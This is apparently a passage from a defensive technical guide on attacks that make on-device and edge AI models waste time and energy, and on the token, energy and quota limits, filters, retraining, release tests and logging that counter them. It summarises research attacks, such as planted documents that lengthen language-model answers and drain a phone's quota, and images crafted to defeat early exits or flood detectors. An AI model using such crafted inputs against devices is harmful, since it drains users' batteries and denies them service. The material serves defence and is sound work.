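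The budget protects the battery, but energy-intensive inputs can still use up the allowance and leave the user without the feature for the rest of the day. The developer can reduce this risk by splitting the allowance, for example into 680 joules for the user's own requests and 400 for text from other people. Incoming messages could then trigger at most two full-length answers a day, leaving three for the user. The wireless thermometer reserves energy for its hourly report for the same reason.

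Retries have to count against the same allowance as the original request. If an app retries three times because its answers are cut off, one request uses 800 joules even though each answer stays within its limit.

### Which controls guarantee a stop

Having software stop generation at a fixed token count is only one way to keep answers short. Gu and colleagues compare four kinds of control for reasoning models and rank them by how strong a guarantee each provides.

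| Control | What it guarantees |
|---|---|
| Enforced stop | A maximum that the operator sets |
| Statistical stopping rule | A statistical result, under stated assumptions |
| Training for brevity | No maximum, but shorter output in tests |
| Request in the prompt | No maximum, and the model may ignore it |

An enforced token limit stops generation no matter what token the model would have produced next. It therefore works even against an attack that alters the model's weights to suppress the end symbol, as long as the attacker can't change the software that counts the tokens.

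A statistical stopping rule ends reasoning earlier on some inputs than on others. *Conformal Thinking*, a method that Gu and colleagues cite, stops the reasoning when the model is confident enough or when more reasoning seems unlikely to help. Statistical guarantees for such rules usually assume that future inputs resemble those used to set the rule, but an attacker can choose inputs that don't.

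Training can shorten a model's reasoning on average. Gu and colleagues report that CoT-Valve, which adjusts a model's weights, cut the reasoning on a set of school mathematics problems from 741 tokens to 225, with less than 0.2% loss of accuracy. At 10 tokens a second, that saves about 52 seconds per problem. But a lower average doesn't rule out a very long answer to an unusual input.

Asking for brevity in the prompt can shorten responses. One such method, Concise CoT, made them about 48% shorter on average. Another, TALE, estimates how hard a question is and puts a token budget in the prompt. But the model may exceed the requested length, and a malicious client can delete the instruction before sending the prompt.

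The weaker controls are still useful because they make a hard limit less harmful. A 400-token limit would cut off much of the reasoning of a model that normally needs 741 tokens. Once training has reduced that need to 225 tokens, the same limit would probably affect far fewer problems.

Gu and colleagues prefer limits that adjust to the difficulty of the question, because a fixed limit can cut off reasoning that a hard question needs. However, an attacker may be able to get a higher limit by making a question look hard, so an adjustable limit also needs a fixed maximum.

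### Default limits in common software

Many programs for running language models leave the output limit to the operator. One of the most common is llama.cpp, which runs models on ordinary computers and phones. As of August 2026, Debian's manual page for llama.cpp's server program, *llama-server*, lists no default limit on output tokens and no default reasoning budget.

The context window then becomes the effective limit. By default, the server uses the model's window size but may reduce it to fit the device's memory. The server also has an option to continue indefinitely after the window is full, which is off by default. With a 32,768-token window, a runaway answer on the example phone could take almost 55 minutes and use about 16,400 joules, or 30% of the battery.

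The server also has a 3,600-second timeout for reading from and writing to the connection. Even if this stopped a runaway answer, an hour would be too long to protect a phone.

Ollama has a similar default output limit, which its *Modelfile Reference* describes as "infinite generation". The *Modelfile Reference* gives a default context window of 2,048 tokens, while Ollama's *Context length* gives about 4,000 for machines with less than 24 gigabytes of graphics memory, 32,000 for those with 24 to 48, and 256,000 above that. An operator who relies on the default window should check its actual value on the machine, because moving the same configuration to a larger server could make the window 64 times as long.

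According to Ollama's *Thinking*, some models have an on/off switch for reasoning and others have named levels. GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, has low, medium and high levels, and users can't turn its reasoning off completely. A lower level may shorten the reasoning, but it doesn't set a maximum number of tokens.

LiteRT-LM, Google's software for running language models on phones and computers, also allows unlimited reasoning by default. According to Google's guide, *LiteRT-LM Python API*, a developer can set a strictly enforced limit on reasoning tokens, or set it to zero to turn reasoning off. A developer can also set a maximum number of output tokens, but the guide gives no default.

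| Software | Default output limit | Default reasoning limit | Default context window |
|---|---|---|---|
| llama.cpp server | None | None | Taken from the model |
| Ollama | None | Depends on the model | About 4,000 to 256,000 tokens, depending on graphics memory |
| LiteRT-LM | Not stated | None | Not stated |

These defaults are more of a concern because models can get stuck in repetition loops. Both llama.cpp and Ollama can penalise tokens the model has recently used, which may break a loop, but both leave this penalty off by default. Docker's *Configuration options*, however, lists a default for llama.cpp that turns the penalty on.

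A setting may also have no effect. The vLLM user found that the program silently ignored a reasoning budget passed in one particular way. Docker warns that its reasoning budget setting does nothing when the model runs in Ollama. A developer can test a limit by setting it very low, such as 20 tokens, and checking that a long request stops there.

On a shared server, clients may be able to send their own limits with each request. The server then has to use the smaller of the client's limit and its own. Otherwise an attacker can get around the server's limit by sending a higher one.

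### Limits built into iPhones

The iPhone's operating system includes a language model that apps can use. The model's context window holds 4,096 tokens per session, according to Apple's *TN3193*, a technical note for developers last revised in March 2026. Instructions, prompts, tool descriptions, tool results and answers all share this space. When the window is full, the app gets an error and has to start a new session.

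The window is a fairly strict limit, but it still allows a long answer. If the input takes up 200 tokens, 3,896 remain for the answer. At the example phone's speed and power, generating them would take six and a half minutes and use about 1,950 joules, nearly twice the daily budget calculated above.

The limit applies to each session, so it doesn't cap the total for a task that uses several. For long articles, Apple suggests summarising each part in a new session and then combining the results. A 30,000-token article split into 3,000-token parts would take ten sessions before the results are combined. An app that accepts articles from the web therefore needs its own limit on the number of parts.

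Developers can also set `maximumResponseTokens`, which cuts off an answer when it reaches a chosen number of tokens. Apple advises using it only to guard against unexpectedly long or runaway answers, because a strict limit can leave a malformed result or a broken sentence such as "A cat is a small". To shorten ordinary answers, Apple recommends asking for a specific length in the prompt or limiting the number of items in a requested list.

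The enforced limit on answer length should be well above the normal length, so that it stops only answers that have gone wrong. The prompt can set the usual length.

Apple also suggests offering the model no more than three to five tools. If the app always needs a tool's result, it should run the tool itself and add the result to the prompt. This removes one decision that an input that triggers heavy computation could influence.

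The window appears to be the same size in iOS 27. An Apple engineer still gives the limit as 4K in *On-device model capabilities, limits, and versioning*, a thread on Apple's developer forum after the company's 2026 developer conference. The engineer adds that the operating system limits how many requests the model handles at once, so an app may have to wait. A long answer in one app might therefore delay another, although the thread doesn't describe a test of this.

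Apps have less access to Apple's foundation model when they are in the background. During the iOS 26 beta, Apple's Ziqiao Chen wrote in *Rate limit exceeded when using Foundation Model framework* that rate limits applied when the phone was on battery power and the app was in the background. According to the less specific answer from 2026, developers should assume that iOS may slow down or cancel excessive background requests.

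### Limits built into Android

Android phones that support Google's Gemini Nano model run it through a system service called AICore. Google's *Overview of the ML Kit GenAI APIs* describes three restrictions:

- Each app has a quota. An app that makes too many requests in a short period gets a "busy" error, and Google suggests waiting longer before each new attempt.
- An app can also exceed a quota over a longer period, such as a day. The name of this error refers to battery use.
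- Only the app at the front of the screen may use the model. Android blocks the others even if they run a foreground service, which normally lets an app keep working while the user does something else.

The last rule prevents a message from starting the shared model while its app is in the background, so an attacker would have to wait until the user opens the app.

An input that takes a lot of computation might still use up an app's quota. Google describes the short-term quota as a limit on the number of requests, so one long answer may count the same as a short one. The longer-term quota probably depends on energy or running time, given the name of its error. If so, a planted document that makes an answer ten times as long would use roughly ten times as much of that quota. A few such documents could leave the app without AI features for the rest of the day.

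This is an inference, because Google doesn't say what the longer-term quota counts or how large it is. A developer could test it by comparing how many short answers and how many long ones the phone allows before it returns the error. Each app has its own quota, so one app exhausting its quota shouldn't affect other apps.

Apps that include their own model and run it with llama.cpp or LiteRT-LM don't use AICore, so its quotas don't apply to them. Their developers have to build an energy budget themselves.

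### Longest measured time and worst-case time

Limits on tokens and depth cap the amount of work, but the time that work takes can still vary. The worst-case execution time (WCET) is the longest a task can take for any permitted input and any state of the hardware and software. Any guaranteed deadline depends on the WCET. Tests alone can't establish it, because the slowest run observed may not be the slowest possible.

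Suppose an engineer times 3,000 camera frames and none is late. The engineer can then be 95% confident that fewer than about one frame in 1,000 is late. At 30 frames a second, one late frame in 1,000 would still mean one every 33 seconds. The estimate also applies only to frames similar to those tested, and an attacker can supply different ones. Testing with known attacks has the same weakness, since a better attack may produce a slower input.

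Forcing the network to do its full computation, as described earlier, prevents the input from changing the amount of work, but the hardware can still cause delays. If a chip normally needs 30 milliseconds for the full computation and heat slows it as much as in the iPhone test, the same work takes 51 milliseconds. Other programs may also slow the network by competing for memory.

A proof of the WCET has to cover all these states. Gu and colleagues note that this is particularly difficult on graphics processors, where shared resources, caches and changing clock speeds affect execution time. For most phones and edge boards, a realistic alternative is to measure how long the full computation takes, add a margin and stop any run that exceeds its time limit.

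That stop may come late if the software checks the time only between steps. When a language model writes 10 tokens a second, the software can check after every token and overrun by about a tenth of a second. Steps are longer when the model reads a prompt. The default maximum batch in llama.cpp is 2,048 tokens, which would take about 10 seconds on the example phone, so software that checks only between batches could miss a deadline by that much. Smaller batches allow more frequent checks but may slow reading.

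### Keeping a usable answer ready

Stopping at the deadline does little good if the device has no result yet. Anytime inference avoids this problem by producing a usable answer early, improving it while time remains and returning the best answer it has when time runs out.

A multi-exit network can work this way because every exit gives a complete answer. After each exit, the software starts the next block only if

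$$t + b \le D$$

where $t$ is the time already used, $b$ is the longest time the next block can take and $D$ is the deadline, less the time needed to deliver the answer.

The example camera from earlier has a 33-millisecond deadline. Its other stages take 16 milliseconds and each of the network's four blocks takes 4, so a full run takes 32. If heat slows everything by 15%, the other stages take 18.4 milliseconds and each block takes 4.6, so a full run takes 36.8 milliseconds and misses the deadline. An anytime version that accounts for the time the other stages take stops after the third block, at 32.2 milliseconds, and returns the answer from that exit.

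The camera no longer needs a proven maximum time for the whole network, but it needs reliable maximum times for the other stages, the first block, and whichever block comes next. If the first exit is late, the camera has no answer to return.

Anytime inference lets the network meet its deadline, but an input that keeps the network uncertain at every exit may still get a wrong answer. Such an input also uses all the available time, so a battery-powered device needs an energy limit as well.

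Text is harder to handle this way because half an answer may be useless. An app could have the model write a one-sentence summary first and then a longer version, and use the summary if time runs out. At 10 tokens a second, a 30-token summary adds 3 seconds to each request. A camera that sends hard images to a server can keep its local answer as a fallback, as in Bounded Escalation.

Gu and colleagues suggest designing early-exit networks to guarantee a maximum depth per unit of time, even when confidence is too low to trigger an exit. They describe this kind of design as largely unexplored.

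### Choosing a model with a fixed cost

A device may not need adaptive computation. The shop camera with two models uses up to 1.2 units of computation per image, while the large model alone always uses 1. If the camera runs on mains power and has a strict deadline, the large model alone is the better choice because its maximum is lower and an attacker has no gate to manipulate.

On battery power, the large model alone would use more than three times as much computation as the adaptive camera's normal average of 0.3 units. A quota can keep most of that saving. If the camera may send at most 20% of the images in any hour to its large model, the average for that hour can't exceed

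$$0.2 + 0.2 \times 1 = 0.4 \text{ units}$$

Once the camera has used up the quota, it reports the small model's answer, which is more likely to be wrong on hard images. An attacker who uses up the quota early could exploit this for the rest of the hour. Shorter periods reduce the problem, because a quota of one image in every five would allow the same average use of the large model but would never leave the camera without it for long.

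Some text tasks can also be done with a fixed amount of computation for an input of a given length. For example, an app that sorts messages into ten categories can use a classifier, which runs the network only once per message. Open-ended writing can't be done this way, so it needs an output limit.

A fixed cost in one stage doesn't fix the cost of the next, as the trackers behind fixed-cost detectors showed.

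### One budget for several stages

A request can stay within each of its limits and still use more energy than the device can spare. Suppose an assistant on the example phone may call up to five tools per request and write up to 400 tokens each time it runs. It runs once before each call and once more for the final answer, so it can write 6 × 400 = 2,400 tokens. That takes four minutes and uses 1,200 joules, which is more than the feature's daily energy budget.

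Separate limits also failed against the attack on linked models mentioned earlier, from *AESOP* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2026). In one of the paper's test systems, which monitors traffic, a detector sends images of people to a face-recognition stage and images of cars to a licence-plate reader. Reading a plate takes about 332 billion operations, roughly 32 times as many as recognising a face. The attack alters an image so that the detector reports many false cars, which all go to the plate reader.

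The table gives the results for ten images on a desktop graphics card. The buffer holds up to 100 items and discards new ones when it is full.

| Condition | Images per second | Plate readings completed | Plate readings discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.578 | 6 | 0 |
| Attack, no limits | 0.006 | 9,315 | 0 |
| Attack, stricter confidence threshold and batching | 0.018 | 5,576 | 0 |
| Attack, batching and buffer | 0.354 | 304 | 9,011 |
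| Attack, all three | 0.396 | 199 | 5,377 |

The stricter threshold removed only 40% of the false cars, because the attack produces high-confidence detections. Batching made each reading faster but didn't reduce the number of readings. Only the buffer restored most of the speed, by discarding more than 96% of the plate readings. It discarded none when there was no attack.

Li and colleagues conclude that a monitoring system with this buffer would fail to record 96% of passing vehicles during an attack. That figure assumes the buffer discards real and false cars at the same rate, and the published counts don't separate the two. The number of false cars is also unusually high, at more than 900 plate readings per image. The detector, RT-DETR, normally returns at most 300 predictions, though the tested version may have had a different setting. The basic problem remains whatever the exact figure,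 because a full buffer discards cars without checking whether they are real.

A limit per image would divide the capacity more fairly. In a larger test without an attack, 100 images needed 64 plate readings, or fewer than one per image. If the system allowed at most ten readings per image, ten attacked images would cause at most 100 readings instead of 9,315. At about 0.19 seconds per reading, that would take 19 seconds instead of half an hour. False cars could still use up the readings needed for real ones in the same image, but not those reserved for other images. On a busy road with more than ten cars in view, the system would miss some even without an attack.

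Li and colleagues propose a similar control but did not test it. Each route through the system would have a budget based on its share of normal traffic. They argue that this would at least show the operator that a route had exceeded its budget, whereas a buffer discards data while the speed looks almost normal.

A budget also needs the right unit, which is seconds for a deadline and joules for a battery. In a simpler version of the traffic system, false cars multiplied the number of operations by 983 and the time by 87. False people multiplied operations by only 336 but time by 305, because the system handled the many small face-recognition tasks mostly one after another. Measured in operations, the false cars would seem the greater danger, although the false people caused the longer delay.

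A total budget follows a request through all its stages. Before each step, the software checks that

$$u + c + r \le B$$

where $u$ is what the request has used so far, $c$ is the most the next step can use, $r$ is the amount reserved for the final answer and $B$ is the total. All four are in the same unit.

Suppose the assistant can use at most 400 joules per task. For each tool call, it writes at most 100 tokens and reads at most 400, which takes 12 seconds and uses 60 joules. It reserves another 50 joules for a final answer of 100 tokens. After five calls it has used 300 joules. A sixth call and the answer would bring the total to 410, so the assistant stops calling tools and answers with the results it has. The task uses at most 350 joules, compared with the 1,200 that the separate limits allowed for writing alone.

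The calculation assumes that the phone keeps its stored results between calls, and the maximum for each step has to come from measurements on the device. The budget also has to include work done before the first check, which would otherwise go uncounted, as the appearance network did under TrackShield's cap.

Little direct evidence supports total budgets so far. Gu and colleagues found no study that tested a defence under attack across several stages and measured both resource use and the final outcome. Until such tests exist, an operator can check a budget by forcing every stage to its limit at once and measuring the whole task. The result may fall short of the true worst case, but it will reveal limits that are safe individually but too high in combination.

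## Filtering, retraining, testing and monitoring

Any request that reaches a hard limit, whether malicious or legitimate, gets a worse answer or none. Filtering and retraining can reduce the number of requests that reach a limit. Testing checks whether the limits work on the finished device, and monitoring tracks how often requests reach them in use.

### Filtering images

*DefQ* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes a filter against DeepSloth, the attack that keeps images from leaving a network at its early exits. The filter changes the image before the network processes it, so it suits a buyer who can't retrain the model.

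Qiu and colleagues' filter against the DeepSloth attack builds on JPEG compression, which many cameras already perform. JPEG divides a picture into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels, describes each block as a mixture of coarse and fine patterns, and rounds the strength of each pattern. Qiu and colleagues compared ordinary images with attacked ones, found that DeepSloth changed some patterns much more than others, and used these differences to decide how coarsely to round each one. They expected the filter to add no computation on a camera, but they tested it on a desktop server and did not measure time or energy on a small device.

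The tests used 1,000 small images and three networks. The table shows the share of images that left at one of the first three exits, which are in the part of the network that would run on the device. The attack is the strongest of the three versions tested.

| Network | Ordinary images | Attacked, no filter | Attacked, with filter | Accuracy on attacked images, without and with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
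| VGG-16 | 55% | 0% | 26% | 13%, 72% |
| ResNet-56 | 20% | 0% | 7% | 21%, 69% |
| MobileNet | 53% | 0% | 27% | 21%, 67% |

The filter restored most of the lost accuracy but only a third to a half of the lost early exits. With VGG-16, the device would still send 74% of attacked images to the server, compared with 45% of ordinary ones. The filter also lowered accuracy on ordinary images by two to three percentage points.

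In their survey, Gu and colleagues say that DefQ restores early exits for more than 85% of images on all three networks. In the original paper, that figure applies only to VGG-16 and includes every image that leaves by the tenth of 14 exits. An exit as late as the tenth doesn't help a device that holds only the first three.

An attacker who knows about the filter is harder to stop. Attackers usually design a change to an image by calculating how the network responds to each pixel. Rounding disrupts that calculation, but an attacker can replace the rounding with a smooth approximation. Qiu and colleagues believed that more advanced filters of the same kind would defeat such attacks too.

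The GateDrain experiments cast doubt on that. Gu and colleagues tested twelve filters that need no training, including JPEG compression, added noise and random resizing. When the attacker ignored the filter, the best one cut the device's offloading from 99.9% of images to 85.6%. When the attacker took the filter into account, the device offloaded at least 99.8% of images with every filter. DefQ was not among the twelve, so its resistance to such an attacker remains untested.

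Filters also affect ordinary images. The strongest settings lowered the small model's accuracy by up to 6.1 percentage points and raised offloading by up to 7.5 points, because degraded images reduce the model's confidence. In the simulated system described earlier, a 7.5-point increase in offloading would keep the server busy about 74% of the time instead of 63%, leaving less spare capacity to absorb an attack.

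The evidence for filters in front of object detectors is similar. Gu and colleagues cite an image-resizing method that cut the running time of non-maximum suppression on an attacked YOLOv5 model by 90%. They also report that, in the EVADE evaluation, JPEG compression returned the number of output boxes on one YOLOv8 model to normal for three of four attacks but left 55 boxes under Overload. A purifier based on an image-generating model returned the number to normal for all four. However, EVADE did not measure either filter's effect on running time, and the purifier might itself take longer to run than a small detector. Neither filter was tested against an attacker who had prepared for it.

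An operator who uses a filter should therefore set the hard limits as if it weren't there.

### Cleaning text

Coalson and colleagues tried a similar approach against WAFFLE, their attack on early exits in text models. They asked ChatGPT to correct 50 attacked texts from each of two tasks. When the task was judging whether one sentence follows from another, the average exit moved from layer 11.5 of 12 to layer 7.5, and accuracy rose from 54% to 66%. When the task was recognising duplicate questions, the average exit moved from layer 9.6 to layer 7.1, and accuracy rose from 56% to 80%. Correcting the texts with Grammarly, a grammar checker, barely changed the exits.

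Cleaning probably works because the attack produces bad English. In a sample of 100 attacked texts, 84 had a verb that didn't match its subject, and 31 had a changed name. Ordinary text can contain similar errors, for example when the writer is still learning the language or a speech recogniser has misheard a word, so it may also pass through more of the network than usual.

This defence makes little sense on a phone. The early exits save part of one pass through a small network, while the cleaning model is much larger and generates corrected text token by token. An attacker could also target the cleaning model with the output-length attacks described earlier. If the phone sends text to an outside service for cleaning, the user loses the privacy of local processing.

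### Retraining text models

Adversarial training adds attacked examples, labelled with the correct answers, to a model's training data. Coalson and colleagues found that the attack no longer slowed the model after this retraining, because early exits then saved almost no computation even without an attack. On the efficacy scale introduced earlier, where 0 means that no input leaves early, the model scored 0.24 on one task and 0.37 on another before retraining. Afterwards it scored 0.04 on both, with or without an attack.

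Loosening the exit rule didn't help much. Three of the four retrained models then scored between 0.05 and 0.13. The fourth scored 0.65, but its accuracy was 53%, little better than guessing between two possible answers. Hong and colleagues also found adversarial training ineffective against DeepSloth.

According to Gu and colleagues, Varma and colleagues had more success by retraining multi-exit BERT models on texts in which about 20% of the words had been swapped at random or replaced with synonyms. Under an attack called SlowBERT, retraining moved the average exit from layer 11.49 to between 6.1 and 6.4, no later than the original model's exits on ordinary text. But accuracy on ordinary text fell by roughly 8 to 18 percentage points, depending on the data.

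When the loss is this large, a developer should also consider a fixed six-layer network. It would do about as much work on average as the retrained model, and no input could make it do more. Whether it would be more accurate depends on the task, so the developer has to train and compare both.

### Retraining object detectors

Retraining has worked better for detectors. *Can't Slow Me Down* found that attacks such as Overload create phantom boxes most easily in the background of an image. Its method trains the detector on attacked images and gives extra weight to the background, so the detector is less likely to mistake road or sky for an object.

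On a Jetson Orin NX, a small NVIDIA board, retraining raised the detector's speed under attack from 13 frames per second to 43, cutting the time per frame from about 77 milliseconds to 23. With a 33-millisecond deadline, the retrained detector would finish each frame about 10 milliseconds early, while the original would take more than twice the allowed time.

The method also works out how many candidate boxes a particular board can handle. If $C$ is the number of candidates, the detector meets its deadline when

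$$\alpha \frac{C^2}{S} + \beta \frac{C}{B} < T - T_{\text{network}}$$

Here $S$ is how fast the board compares boxes, $B$ is how fast it moves data between its graphics processor and its ordinary processor, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are scaling constants. $T$ is the time available per frame, and $T_{\text{network}}$ is the part of that time the neural network needs. The first term matters most on small boards, which have few computing cores. On desktop graphics cards, moving the data becomes the bottleneck.

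An operator could use the same calculation to cap the number of candidates admitted. A low cap may still reject real objects in a crowd, but retraining makes this less likely during an attack because each phantom box the detector no longer proposes leaves room for a real object. The cap remains necessary because the figure of 43 frames a second comes from known attacks, and a new attack might produce more boxes.

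### Why detection is hard

Blocking only crafted inputs is difficult because, as Gu and colleagues point out, a legitimate input can use the same resources as a crafted one. For example, a street camera's detector proposes many boxes during a festival, and a reasoning model generates many tokens for a hard question. Checking the answers may not help either, since several attacks leave them correct.

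Suppose a server receives 10,000 requests a day, of which 10 are crafted. A detector that catches 90% of the crafted requests and wrongly flags 1% of the legitimate ones raises 9 correct alarms and about 100 false ones. If the server blocked every flagged request, it would refuse about 11 legitimate requests for each crafted one it stopped.

Real detectors can do much worse. Gu and colleagues cite tests in which detectors for reasoning models missed nearly all the attack prompts. An attacker can also keep changing an input until the detector accepts it, but this tactic doesn't work against a hard limit.

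Software can easily measure some warning signs, such as an unusually low number of zeros in a network's activations, which makes zero-skipping hardware less effective. But photographs with a lot of sky or water also produce few zeros, so a low count alone doesn't show that someone made the image to waste energy.

Detection is therefore more useful for choosing a mild response than for deciding whom to block. A server could, for instance, give a suspicious request lower priority or a smaller token budget, so that an honest user would wait longer or get a shorter answer but still get one. The operator has to check that attackers can't exploit this response. Gu and colleagues cite a case in which a safety check that declines doubtful inputs became a target because an attacker could trigger refusals on purpose.

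### Searching for costly inputs

Tests with average inputs reveal little about the requests that cause trouble. *DeepPerform* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2022) presents a tool that searches for images requiring heavy computation before a network is released. It trains a second network to alter ordinary images slightly so that the network under test performs more operations. Once trained, the tool produces a test image in 6 to 10 milliseconds. Its images raised the number of operations by up to 552%, or to about 6.5 times the original.

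The tool uses the number of operations as its guide because time and energy vary from run to run and would need many repeated measurements. To check this choice, Chen and colleagues measured five combinations of network and image set on a Jetson TX2, an older NVIDIA board, using unaltered test images. The table compares the highest value for each with the mean when the networks ran on the board's ordinary processor.

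| Network and images | Operations, highest ÷ mean | Time, highest ÷ mean | Energy, highest ÷ mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| SkipNet, CIFAR-10 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 4.1 |
| BlockDrop, CIFAR-10 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 4.7 |
| DeepShallow, CIFAR-100 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.5 |
| RaNet, CIFAR-100 | 4.5 | 14 | 16 |
| DeepShallow, SVHN | 1.6 | 1.7 | 3.9 |

For DeepShallow, time and energy had correlations of at least 0.95 with the number of operations. For SkipNet and RaNet, the correlations were only 0.64 to 0.68, and some of the highest time and energy measurements may come from other activity on the board. Operation counts are a good guide for the search, but the developer still has to run the resulting images on the device.

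For each network, Chen and colleagues also charged a Samsung Galaxy S9+ enough to classify 10,000 ordinary images. With what they describe as random perturbations added to the images, the phone classified 3,576 to 6,332 before the battery ran out, so the average image used about 1.6 to 2.8 times as much energy. In four of the five cases, this increase was larger than expected from the operations column, which is another reason to measure energy directly. If the perturbations were truly random, sensor noise might have a similar effect without an attacker.

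A small team can start without a special tool by running a few thousand ordinary inputs, ranking them by how much computation each one uses, and keeping the top 1%. The set should also include scenes with fog, dusk or crowds, noisy recordings, and long documents. If the product includes a filter, the developer has to run the search with the filter on. Otherwise the developer repeats the weaker half of the GateDrain experiment and may think the filter works.

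### A release test on the real device

The release test uses the finished product, with the compressed model, the final thresholds and all limits in place. The developer runs ordinary inputs first as a baseline and then the costly ones. Both sets need to run under several conditions:

- with the device cool and fully charged
- after sustained work, once heat has stopped lowering the speed any further
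- with the battery low enough to trigger power saving, or with little stored energy on a solar device
- with other apps or clients active

Testing a phone while it is hot can reveal failures that don't occur when it is cool. Suppose an app on the example phone limits answers to 400 tokens and 60 seconds. When cool, the phone generates 10 tokens a second and finishes the longest answer in 40 seconds. If heat slows it as much as it slowed the iPhone described earlier, the same answer would need 68 seconds, so the time limit would stop it after about 350 tokens.

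Five measurements cover most of what can go wrong:

| Measurement | What to record | What an average would hide |
|---|---|---|
| Tail latency | The 99th percentile and the longest time from request to usable result | A few very slow requests |
| Energy per request | Joules above idle, until the device is idle again | Work that continues after the answer |
| Missed deadlines | The share missed and the longest run of misses | Many misses in a row |
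| Recovery time | The time from the last costly input until ordinary requests are back to normal speed | Heat and backlogs that outlast the input |
| Lost work | Requests cut short, dropped, refused or answered by a fallback | A device that stays fast by discarding work |

Measuring the 99th percentile of response time reliably takes many requests, because in a test with 100 it depends on the one or two slowest, while in a test with 10,000 a hundred requests lie above it. To measure recovery, the developer can send inputs that require heavy computation for ten minutes, then ordinary ones every few seconds until their response times return to the baseline. On a shared server, the developer also has to record the delay for other clients.

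Gu and colleagues recommend that anyone who publishes a test also report what the attacker knows, which benign inputs serve as the baseline and which limits were active. These details also help developers compare releases. A new threshold, a different compression method or an update to the serving software can change the resources each input uses, so each of these changes calls for a new test.

### What to log in service

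A release test can't include every input that users and strangers will send. Logs from devices in service show whether costs are drifting, and they don't need to contain any prompts, pictures, recordings or answers. For each request, a device or server can record:

- the versions of the model and software, and the limits in force
- the size of the input in tokens, pixels or seconds
- the counts that determine the cost, such as the exit used, candidate boxes, tracks, output and reasoning tokens, and tool calls
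- waiting time and running time, recorded separately
- temperature, battery level and, if available, energy used
- why the request ended, such as a normal finish, a token limit, a timeout, a refusal or a fallback
- the general type of source, such as the user, an incoming message or a web page

Even these numbers can reveal something about the content. Gu and colleagues cite an attack that recovered users' queries from the number of tokens produced at each step by one method of speeding up language models. A safer design keeps the detailed records on the device for a short time and sends only totals, such as how many requests reached each limit in an hour. Storing a hash of each prompt (a short code computed from its text) isn't a safe substitute, because anyone with the log can hash likely prompts and look for matches.

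Small sensors also have to save energy on logging. Sending a report after every wake-up could use more energy than the model does, so a sensor can keep a few counters and add them to a message it already sends.

The share of requests that reach a limit is a good warning signal. If 1% normally do, then on a server that handles 1,000 requests an hour, about 10 will reach the limit each hour, and chance alone would rarely push that number above 20. A jump to 40 is worth investigating even if the average response time has hardly changed.

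Comparing devices can help find the cause without looking at anyone's data. Fog affects all the outdoor cameras in an area, while a faulty update affects every device with the same software version. If one camera suddenly sends nearly every image to the server and its neighbours don't, someone should check its lens and view.

### Evidence from outside the laboratory

The attacks on models described so far were researchers' experiments, including the one on Microsoft's live translation service. These experiments show what crafted inputs can do, but not how often anyone uses such inputs against deployed phones, cameras or edge servers.

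The closest cases from real use, both described earlier, are the signs of outside access on open Ollama servers and the ordinary documents that sent a model into reasoning loops. Neither is a documented case of a crafted input draining a device or making it miss deadlines.

This doesn't show that such attacks are rare. A phone owner who notices a flat battery, or an operator who notices a slow camera, has little reason to suspect a particular message or image. Without records of how much computation each request used, neither could easily identify the input responsible.

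Research on device security has also paid more attention to other threats. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 71 peer-reviewed works from 2019 to 2025. About a third of the attack papers concerned adversarial attacks, mostly inputs designed to cause wrong answers. The review found no defence papers for that category. About half of the defences protected the model from theft. The review rates defences by their effect on confidentiality and integrity but not on availability, so a buyer could not use it to choose a device that keeps working under attack.

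### Guidance and law

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes security advice for developers, includes "unbounded consumption" in its 2025 list of the ten main risks for applications built on language models. The entry covers denial of service, unexpected bills and attackers copying a model through repeated queries. OWASP recommends checking input size, limiting the rate of requests, setting timeouts, monitoring resource use and designing the application to keep working partially under heavy load. This advice fits a shared edge server well. On a phone, a developer also needs an energy budget like the one described earlier.

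NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning gives developers and researchers common terms, and it classifies attacks that raise energy use or delay as attacks on availability. It sets no limits on time or energy per request.

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, is binding. It applies to most hardware and software sold in the EU that connects to a device or network. Where the manufacturer's risk assessment shows that they are relevant, the requirements include:

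- protecting the availability of the product's essential functions, also after an incident, with measures against denial of service
- limiting the harm that the product does to the availability of other devices and networks
- recording and monitoring relevant internal activity, with a way for the user to opt out
- processing only the data that the product needs

The second requirement could matter for a camera that offloads hard images, because thousands of them might overload a shared server at once. The Act doesn't mention inputs that make AI models do extra computation, so the manufacturer has to decide in the risk assessment whether they threaten an essential function. A person detector in an alarm system probably has an essential function, while an app that suggests captions for holiday photos probably doesn't.

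Under the Act as adopted, most requirements apply from 11 December 2027. The reporting duties begin earlier, on 11 September 2026, and also cover products already on the market. A manufacturer that learns of an actively exploited vulnerability or a severe security incident must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours.
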